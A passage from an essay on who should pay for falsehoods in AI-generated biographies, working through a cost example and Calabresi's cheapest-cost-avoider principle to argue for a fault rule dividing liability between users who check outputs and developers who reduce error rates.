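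If developers paid for all the harm, users would have less reason to check generated work. Suppose one generated biography in 1,000 contains a falsehood that costs its subject $20,000, or $20 per biography on average. A check costs $5 and catches nine falsehoods in ten, which cuts the average harm to $2. A checked biography therefore costs society $7 instead of $20. But if the developer always pays, a user who cares only about their own budget will skip the check. The developer may also decide that $20 is too much to risk on a text worth 50 cents, and stop its model from writing about living people, even accurately.

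If the committee always pays for the harm, it will check the biographies. But the developer would have little financial reason to halve the error rate, even if doing so took only 10 cents per biography and saved another $1 on each one after checking. Committees could switch to a more accurate model, but none writes enough biographies to notice the difference between one error in 1,000 and one in 2,000.

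Both sides therefore need to bear some of the cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident costs should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Here the committee can most cheaply catch an error in a particular sentence, and the developer can most cheaply lower the overall error rate. A fault rule can divide the cost this way by making the committee pay when it fails to check and the developer pay when it neglects a cheap improvement. But the rule works against developers only if claimants can find out what the developers knew and tried. Europe's disclosure duties could give claimants that evidence in cases of physical injury. The bassist would have to get it through an ordinary lawsuit, and with $20,000 at stake she would probably sue only the committee.
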